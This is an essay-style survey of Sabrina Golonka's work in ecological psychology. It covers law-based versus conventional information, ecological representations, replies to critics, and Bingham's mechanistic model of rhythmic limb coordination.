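Whether information is law-based or conventional does not depend on whether the case is natural, social or linguistic. The waggle dance, by which a honeybee directs others to food, is natural but conventional, while the pedestrian uses a manufactured sign as law-based information. Turn-taking is social and linguistic, but it relies on law-based information. Golonka cites a model by Margaret Wilson and Thomas Wilson in which people time their turns by a cycle that matches the speaker's syllable rate. The bee's training with cards involves neither language nor other bees, but it relies on conventional information.

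A single utterance can involve both law-based and conventional information. Someone saying "Pick up the glass from the table" controls her mouth using the sound and feel of her own speech, which are law-based information. The words "Pick up the…" also help her select "glass" as the next word, which depends on convention. Golonka therefore wants researchers to study one behaviour at a time.

The banana example is hard to fit into this scheme. The light reaching the eye specifies the colour of the skin, and plant biology links that colour to sweetness. Golonka counts the information as law-based because ripeness causes the colour. But if such a remote cause counts, so does a speaker's wish for the glass, which is also a cause of the sound "glass". A commenter on the 2014 talk made a similar point about speakers' intentions. Golonka replied that the link between an intention and the particular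 words is conventional. This seems right, since a French speaker with the same wish would make a different sound, but her definition needs more detail about which causes count.

### What conventions can and cannot do

Golonka gives two reasons for keeping the distinction. First, where a law holds, detecting the information guarantees that the property is present. Conventional information does not guarantee this, since an experimenter can put out the card without the food. Second, conventions can change. This lets words acquire new uses, but it also means that a trained rat may keep pressing a key after the food stops coming.

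Her other reason is that continuous control of action normally requires law-based information. She allows one exception, for devices that replace sight with touch by vibrating in proportion to an object's distance. People can use the vibrations to guide their movements, and Golonka treats them as an imitation of law-based information. The exception suggests that control requires only a pattern that tracks the world closely from moment to moment, which laws usually provide.

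Her claim about control may be testable, but she makes it harder to refute by counting any influence on "the manner in which an action unfolds" as action selecting. If a passenger calls out "left a bit, a bit more, stop" while a driver reverses, the words seem to control the action, but Golonka could describe this as a string of selections. A fair test would have to define in advance where selecting ends and control begins.

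Golonka also uses the distinction to explain what is special about human language. Vervet monkeys have a fixed set of calls, though what the calls do depends somewhat on context. Songbirds learn their songs, but the songs' function is fixed. People learn both how to produce words and how to use them, and both can change within a lifetime. She concludes that language demands more of the brain than these other systems do.

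### Learning and keeping to a convention

A child who learns the word "glass" in one kitchen can respond to it in another years later. Something has to persist in between, and the obvious candidate is a mental representation of the word's meaning.

Golonka replies that only an outside observer can tell laws from conventions. A bee learning that a blue card goes with food and a person learning that yellow bananas are ripe are both learning to use a pattern. A less reliable link may change how learning proceeds, but she considers this a difference of degree. So if people can learn to use law-based information without representations, they can learn words without representations too. This conclusion depends heavily on its premise, and she acknowledges that showing that language doesn't need representations will take "a good argument".

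Wilson tried to strengthen the reply in *From specification to convention* (2015). He argued that people use light without storing the laws of optics in their heads, so they don't need to store the rules of English either. They only have to learn that acting on certain patterns works, and it works because enough other people act the same way. When a commenter, Ed, asked how a listener gets from the sound "dog" to the animal, Wilson answered that the link lies in how people use the sound, and that the convention "isn't stored in me anywhere, it lives in my activity."

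Another commenter agreed with nearly all of this but thought that learning must leave a neural structure that matches a pattern to an action. In that sense, the animal stores the convention without knowing it. This seems hard to deny, and Golonka's paper allows for something similar. In her example, a listener who has already seen the glass may look straight at it on hearing the word, while a newcomer has to scan the room. Golonka says the earlier experience changed the listener's brain and body.

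Wilson's comparison with optics is therefore limited, because English would disappear if everyone forgot it, while light would behave the same even if everyone forgot the laws of optics. A convention depends on lasting changes in the people who follow it. Golonka can deny that these changes represent anything, but the listener who looks at the right spot has still retained something about where the glass was. The 2013 method of disturbing one resource at a time, which Golonka recommends here too, could show that earlier experience matters, but not whether its lasting effect is a representation.

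*Attentional actions* (Van den Herik, 2018) gives a more specific account of how words might be learned than Golonka does. In its example, a child makes a sound vaguely like "table" near a table, and the caregiver praises the child as if it had made a statement. Through many such exchanges, the child learns to use the word to direct other people's attention. However, the example deals with concrete words for observable things, which are the easiest for a theory without representations to explain.

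In *Individualization Without Internalization*, Van Dijk (2025) examines how people keep to a norm when nobody is there to enforce it, as when an inner voice tells someone not to take a third cookie. Van Dijk argues that people who grow up in communal practices learn to notice how those practices respond to what they do, without the norm moving into their heads. This is close to Wilson's idea that conventions exist in activity, and it leaves open the same question of what changes in a person who acquires the skill.

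### Looser definitions of information

Bruineberg, Chemero and Rietveld (2018), in *General ecological information supports engagement with affordances for 'higher' cognition*, count Golonka among those who take a narrow view of affordances. They propose a broader kind of information, which exists wherever the occurrence of one thing makes another likely. An unopened beer can is informative about beer because such cans usually contain it. Someone in an Amsterdam apartment can use the kitchen clock to tell when to leave for the tram, so catching the tram is an affordance even with the curtains drawn. In their account, law-based information is a special case in which the link has no exceptions.

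Wilson objected in *General Ecological Information Does Not Support the Perception of Anything* (2018) that these regularities hold between things in the world and do not themselves structure light. The drinker gets only the light from the can. Wilson thought Golonka had already solved this problem, because a person can use the same light both to guide a hand to the can, a law-based use, and to help choose that can over a Coke can, a conventional use.

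The two sides are closer than Wilson's title suggests. Bruineberg and colleagues agree that the person in the apartment has to see the clock by ordinary lawful means before she can use it, and that she need not know why the regularity holds. Much of the dispute is about what to call "information" and "affordances". Golonka's terms have the advantage of separating what can steer a movement from what can only prompt one.

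Kiverstein and Rietveld have a more fundamental objection. They call the distinction between law-based and conventional information "problematic" because it suggests that the physical world came first and social life was added later. In their view, people's surroundings are already "enlanguaged", meaning that speaking and writing have helped shape what things afford. When an architect says that a door is "too low", the remark is a way of engaging with the door, not a report of an already complete thought. Their criticism applies better to Gibson's 1966 remark than to Golonka, because she counts bee dances as conventional and finds law-based information within conversation.

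Some ecological psychologists would still use affordances to explain all behaviour. *Higher order affordances*, a 2024 paper, claims that every affordance, including those involved in remembering and imagining, structures light, sound or other energy according to a law. This is close to the assumption Golonka set out to question. To apply it to words, someone would have to identify the law that links "glass" to glasses. *Utterances as tool-mediated specifications of affordances* allows conventions to specify affordances, which is a contradiction under Golonka's definitions.

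Jones and Read (2023), in *Mythbusters united?*, question the idea of language that ecological psychologists inherited from Gibson. Gibson rejected the view that perceiving means receiving and decoding messages, but he accepted it for speech and writing. Jones and Read compare his work with that of the linguist Roy Harris, who held that people make signs as they act rather than finding them ready-made. Golonka also avoids decoding, but she usually starts with an existing convention and asks how someone learns to use it. If Harris was right, she would also need to explain how people create and renew conventions as they talk.

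## Representations outside the head and mechanisms of behaviour

Golonka had blogged against mental representations for more than five years when she decided, in December 2015, that ecological information might be a representation. She explained why in *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015). She had been reading a 1998 paper by the philosopher William Bechtel about the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed.

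In a centrifugal governor, a steam engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms that carry heavy balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms partly close the steam valve, so the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor in 1995 to show how cognition might work without representations, since the arms, valve and engine simply keep influencing one another. Golonka had always liked this argument, but Bechtel persuaded her that the governor may contain a representation after all. The angle of the arms stands in for the engine's speed, which affects the valve only through that angle.

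Bechtel used a 1980 definition by Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, in which X designates Y for a process P if P's behaviour depends on Y when P takes X as input. In the governor, X is the angle of the arms, Y is the engine's speed and P is the operation of the valve. Ecological information fits this definition just as well. For an outfielder, X is the ball's apparent motion, Y is its flight and P is the fielder's running.

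The definition Golonka had used in 2010 required a representation to be an internal state. Newell's does not, so she could accept representations while still denying that cognition needs any inside the head. She also saw a practical advantage, because researchers can measure a pattern in light and check how it relates to the world, whereas nobody knew how to match a mental representation to particular brain activity. She called the idea "wonderfully subversive" but warned that she might denounce it the next day.

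A commenter questioned whether these representations could be completely external, giving the example of an intercom. The voltage in the wire stands in for the speaker's voice, and the wire is part of the intercom. By the same reasoning, the commenter argued, the signals between a listener's ears and brain should also count as representations. Golonka agreed about the intercom and tentatively called the neural activity a representation. She later told the commenter that the debate had interested her so much that she had written an 8,000-word paper about it.

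Wilson recalled in the blog post *Ecological Representations* (2016) that he first heard of the idea in a text message from Golonka that began "Holy crap". A cognitive science journal rejected their manuscript, so they posted it as a preprint and asked readers to find what was wrong with it. The final version appeared in *Ecological Psychology* three years later.

### What representations are for

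In *Ecological Representations*, Golonka and Wilson (2019) use the example of a falling branch to show why psychologists wanted representations. If the branch someone is sitting on breaks, gravity explains why they move. It is harder to explain why they move when a branch falls nearby, and harder still when they only worry that one might fall. An internal stand-in could explain how people act on things that are out of reach or not there at all.

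They argue that mental representations have two unsolved problems. The grounding problem is how a symbol gets its meaning. If the link between a symbol and a thing is arbitrary, something has to interpret the symbol, and if the interpreter also works with symbols, something has to interpret those. The second problem, system-detectable error, is how a system can discover its errors from its own resources. A child reading printed words cannot tell from the letters alone when she has misread one, so she needs a teacher, but the brain has no teacher to compare its symbols with the world.

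Ecological information is supposed to avoid the grounding problem through specification. The pattern that carries the information differs from its source. For example, a description of a moving object in terms of forces includes its mass, while the pattern the object creates in light has only positions, motions and times. But if the pattern specifies its source, it can still stand in for that source without an interpreter.

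Golonka and Wilson argue that errors can occur when someone relies on a pattern that does not specify what matters for the task. The action then fits the world badly, and the person can detect the mismatch and switch to a better pattern. Golonka and Wilson cite experiments in which people learned to judge the relative mass of colliding balls.

This explains how people might correct themselves, but it changes what counts as an error. Philosophers usually require that a representation can be wrong, as when someone remembers green walls as blue. A pattern that specifies its source cannot be wrong about it, so the error is relying on that pattern for the task. The grounding also covers less than it first appears to, because much of the second half of the paper is about words, which are connected to things only by convention.

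### Brain activity and absent things

Golonka and Wilson propose that the nervous system connects information to behaviour by preserving the structure of the information. In one of the few relevant studies, Audrey van der Meer and colleagues recorded infants' brain activity while something appeared to loom towards them. Infants did better at the task when their brain activity followed the looming pattern more closely, and the two changed together as the infants grew. This fits the proposal, but it would also fit many representational theories, in which brain activity should also track what a person sees.

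Golonka and Wilson suggest that people can think about absent things because some of this activity can recur without the information that first caused it. The recurring activity can select an action but not control it. They cite a study in which experienced drivers, who could steer when they saw the road, could not mime steering realistically without it and often made movements that would have been disastrous in real driving.

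Neural activity is most likely to recur if its pattern is short, simple and well practised, and something sets it off. The main example is inner speech. Someone who reads "Danger: Bear Inside" on a door may hear the words in their head, and the neural activity for "bear" helps select running away, though they still need to see where they are going. A red circle on the door could have the same effect on someone who had learned what it meant.

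Golonka and Wilson extend this account to more abstract thought. Repeated encounters with things of one type would leave a stable core of activity, which could work as a concept. One piece of activity could set off another, depending on past learning and the present situation. The letter A usually brings B to mind, but during *West Side Story* it may bring to mind a line from a song. Talking about unicorns needs no special explanation in their account, because the word "unicorn" is a tool for selecting what people say and do next, whether or not it refers to anything.

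The account has two gaps. First, it relies on repetition, yet people remember things that happened once. In one of Golonka and Wilson's own examples, a person orders decaf at lunch after remembering how much coffee they drank that morning, but no well-practised pattern obviously corresponds to that morning's coffee. The second gap, also present in Golonka's earlier account of language, is sentence structure. A chain of associations does not by itself explain why "the dog chased the bear" and "the bear chased the dog" mean different things. Golonka and Wilson acknowledge in a footnote that research on the limits of such chains may help refine their analysis.

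In *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), who are also critics of representations, treat remembering and planning as activities that extend over time, in which people coordinate with the many affordances of their social and material surroundings. Golonka and Wilson reply that nobody has explained how people could perceive affordances defined so broadly. Their own account at least predicts something experimenters can look for, the recurrence of activity resembling the original pattern.

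Golonka and Wilson do not insist on the word "representation" and say their analysis does not depend on it. They use it partly to bring the brain and learning back into ecological psychology. They think Gibson made a "public relations mistake" with the name "direct perception", because it suggested that perceiving takes no work. Three years later Wilson conceded that the title *Ecological Representations* might have been a public relations error too.

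### Objections to external representations

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised the oldest of the objections against Gibson in 1981. They argued that he had set no limit on what information can specify. If people directly perceive whatever they can recognise, "direct perception" is only a new name for recognition. They added that an organism detects only light, so it must infer surfaces from that light.

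Michael Turvey and colleagues replied by limiting direct perception to patterns governed by natural law, a restriction Golonka later adopted in her work on language. They argued that an organism can respond to a lawful pattern without knowing the law. In her 2015 post, Golonka accepted that Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticisms also applied to her idea. She thought she could refute them but left that for later, and the 2019 paper relies on Turvey's answer. This restriction does set a limit, but it also excludes a great deal from direct perception. For instance, no law makes a forged banknote look forged if the forger is good enough. Golonka's earlier work on conventional information had already conceded much of this for language.

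Jim Hamlyn, who had been commenting on the blog, wrote a long critique of the 2016 preprint. He argued that Newell's definition is too broad, because a honeybee can use sugar syrup as if it were honey, but the syrup does not represent honey. In his view, effects do not represent their causes, and only creatures that can accept one thing in place of another produce representations.

One of the two bloggers answered Hamlyn point by point in *Reply to Hamlyn* (2016). The blogger agreed that effects do not represent their causes, but thought Hamlyn had misapplied the definition. The blogger argued that a scientist can explain how syrup affects a bee's body without mentioning honey, but nobody can explain why an animal responds to a pattern in light without mentioning what the pattern specifies, since animals evolved to respond to such patterns only because of what they specify.

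The reply works for digestion but less well for taste. Bees presumably evolved to like sweetness because it marks nectar, so a full explanation of why a bee drinks syrup has to include nectar. Whether something counts as a representation then depends on which of the bee's responses one wants to explain.

Hamlyn also complained that if the neural activity does not enrich, model or predict anything, it is a representation in name only. The blogger answered that a representation's basic function is to stand in for something, and that everything else is an unnecessary assumption inherited from cognitive science.

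Radical enactivists object to representations of any kind in basic cognition. For Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, a state has content only if it can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate. Tree rings vary with a tree's age, but they are neither true nor false, so by this standard they have no content. Hutto and Myin say nobody has explained how such covariation could give rise to content, and they call this the hard problem of content. In 2016 Myin accused ecological psychologists of keeping the content-carrying vehicles of standard cognitive science and merely moving them outside the head.

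Segundo-Ortin, Heras-Escribano and Raja (2019) deny the charge and defend the approach in *Ecological psychology is radical enough*. They argue that specification is only lawful covariation between environment, information and perception. In their view, information is meaningful because it lets an organism act, and this involves nothing that could be true or false.

Golonka and Wilson can't use this defence so easily, since they had deliberately done much of what Myin described. If a representation must be capable of being false, their external patterns do not qualify, and the enactivists disagree with them only about the word "representation". But then the claim to have solved the grounding problem looks weaker, because that problem was about content. If a representation only has to stand in for something, the patterns qualify, but so do the governor's arms, and most people who argue about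 mental representations require more than that.

### Functional and mechanistic models

The second 2019 paper is about what counts as an explanation. In 2010, Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen had challenged cognitive scientists to build mechanistic models, whose parts and operations correspond to real ones in the system being explained. A functional model describes only what a system can do. A functional model of a car would include the capacity to stop, while a mechanistic one would include the brake line.

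Wilson (2022), in *Ecological Mechanistic Research and Modelling*, uses memory to illustrate the limits of functional models. Psychologists divided memory into short-term and long-term systems, then subdivided those as experiments revealed differences in what people could remember. They learned a lot this way, but these divisions do not show how a brain or body remembers. In the 1980s and 1990s, two very different kinds of model could both reproduce how children learn past tenses, and researchers argued for years without settling which was right.

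A researcher building a mechanistic model has to take the system apart at the right scale. Golonka and Wilson (2019), in *Ecological Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, illustrate this with an example from Bechtel. Some nineteenth-century scientists tried to explain fermentation as a series of smaller fermentations, which explained very little. Others counted the atoms that sugar gained or lost, which left too many possibilities open. Researchers made progress when they found the biochemical steps in between.

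Golonka and Wilson argue that ecological information is the right scale for explaining behaviour, since organisms have no other contact with things they are not touching. They note that people do badly when this information is missing. For example, people are poor at judging whether a floor will be slippery before they step on it, because there is no friction between two surfaces until they meet, so nothing in the light specifies it beforehand.

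### Bingham's model of rhythmic movement

Golonka and Wilson's worked example is Geoffrey Bingham's model of people moving two limbs in rhythm. Wilson took part in many of the experiments behind the model. Golonka's contribution, with Wilson, was to argue that it is a mechanistic explanation.

Relative phase measures how far one limb is ahead of the other in its cycle. At 0° both limbs do the same thing at the same time, and at 180° they do opposite things. Without training, people can steadily maintain only these two patterns, and 0° is easier. As they speed up, 180° becomes unstable, and at about three to four cycles a second they slip into 0°.

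The best-known model of this, by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz, uses the function V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ, where φ is the relative phase. Plotted as a landscape, V has a deep valley at 0° and a shallower one at 180°, and coordination tends to move downhill. Faster movement corresponds to a smaller b relative to a, and the valley at 180° disappears once b falls to a quarter of a. The model captures the pattern very well, but a and b do not stand for any part of a person.

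Bingham started with a single limb. When experimenters briefly pushed a rhythmically moving limb off course, it returned to its rhythm but at a different point in the cycle. This suggests that the limb's own state drives it, since an independent clock would have brought it back on schedule. Bingham treated the limb as a damped spring, which fits physiological evidence on how muscles control movement:

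ẍ + bẋ + kx = c sin Φ

Here x is the limb's position, ẋ its velocity and ẍ its acceleration, b is damping (unrelated to the b above), k is stiffness and c sets the strength of the drive. Φ is the limb's phase, worked out from its position and velocity alone. To coordinate two limbs, Bingham let each one respond to the perceived phase of the other:

ẍ₁ + bẋ₁ + kx₁ = c sin(Φ₂) P

ẍ₂ + bẋ₂ + kx₂ = c sin(Φ₁) P

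P = sgn[sin(Φ₁) sin(Φ₂) + α(ẋ₁ − ẋ₂)N]

P is the perceived relative direction of the limbs. The function sgn gives +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. Since sin Φ has the same sign as a limb's velocity, P is +1 when the limbs move in the same direction and −1 when they move in opposite directions. N is random noise, and α scales its effect.

At 0° the two velocities are equal, so the noise term vanishes and P stays at +1. At 180° the velocities are opposite, so the noise is large, grows as the limbs speed up, and sometimes gives P the wrong sign. At 90° P changes sign every quarter of a cycle even without noise, so the limbs have no steady signal to follow. The model therefore reproduces the main findings using information that people can perceive.

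Several experiments support putting perception at the centre:

- The same pattern appears when two people coordinate by watching each other, so it cannot come only from the wiring of one body.
- People who merely watched moving dots judged 0° the most stable, 180° less so and 90° the least.
- When experimenters disturbed the relative speed, frequency or position of such dots, most people could still judge relative phase, though less precisely. Relative direction was the one candidate they could not disturb without destroying the coordination.
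- People who learned to see 90° clearly got better at producing it straight away, without practising the movement.

The last result is the most persuasive, because it is hard to explain if the difficulty lies in the muscles. The two models also differ on learning. Kelso and a colleague predicted from the landscape that people would find it harder to learn patterns near 0° than near 180°, because the deeper valley would pull them in. Two later studies found the opposite, which makes sense if people see small differences more clearly near 0°.

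Some terms in Bingham's model may not correspond to real parts. The noise term reproduces the finding that people judge direction less well when the limbs' speeds differ, but it does not explain why, so by Golonka and Wilson's own standard it is still functional rather than mechanistic. The model also has no part for the brain, and it covers only the control of a movement already under way. Golonka and Wilson offer no comparable equations for the example of the bear behind the door.

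Other ecological psychologists doubt that behaviour can have mechanisms of this kind. Tony Chemero and Michael Silberstein argue that an organism and its surroundings affect each other so closely that researchers cannot study the parts separately, and that a model can explain by predicting well. Wilson answered in 2022 that a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. He also noted that Bingham had studied single limbs and perceptual judgements separately and then successfully recombined them. This shows that decomposition can work for one fairly simple task, and Wilson claims only that it is sometimes possible.

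### Later work and reception

Wilson has since taken both arguments further on his own. In *Interface Theory vs Gibson* (2021), he applied the grounding argument to Donald Hoffman's interface theory, which compares perception to computer icons that hide the machinery underneath. Wilson argued that Hoffman's theory is a fairly standard representational one, and that its startling conclusions come from leaving the grounding problem unsolved. In 2022, Wilson reported that a new version of Bingham's model included learning. The new version drew on evidence that people who master coordination at 90° do so by switching from using relative direction to using relative position.

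In 2025 and 2026, researchers seem to have taken up the problems raised in the 2019 papers more than the proposed solutions. *The illusion of internal models in biological movement*, a recent review, cites Wilson and Golonka for the idea that perception and action continually constrain each other, the less disputed part of their work. At the 2025 European Workshop on Ecological Psychology in Leeds, Harjo de Poel and colleagues still described coordination as two coupled oscillators drawn towards 0° and 180° (*EWEP16 abstract book*, 2025). *Higher order affordances* uses the affordance-based approach that Golonka and Wilson advised against.

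In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, a preprint prompted partly by a discussion with Wilson, Facchin judges that attempts to explain thought about absent things without representations have so far failed to convince people who believe in representations. Facchin, who also rejects representations, thinks the challenge rests on the false assumption that the information people need for such thought is generally missing from their surroundings. If Facchin is right, Golonka and Wilson may have conceded too much by looking for something in the brain to stand in for the bear.
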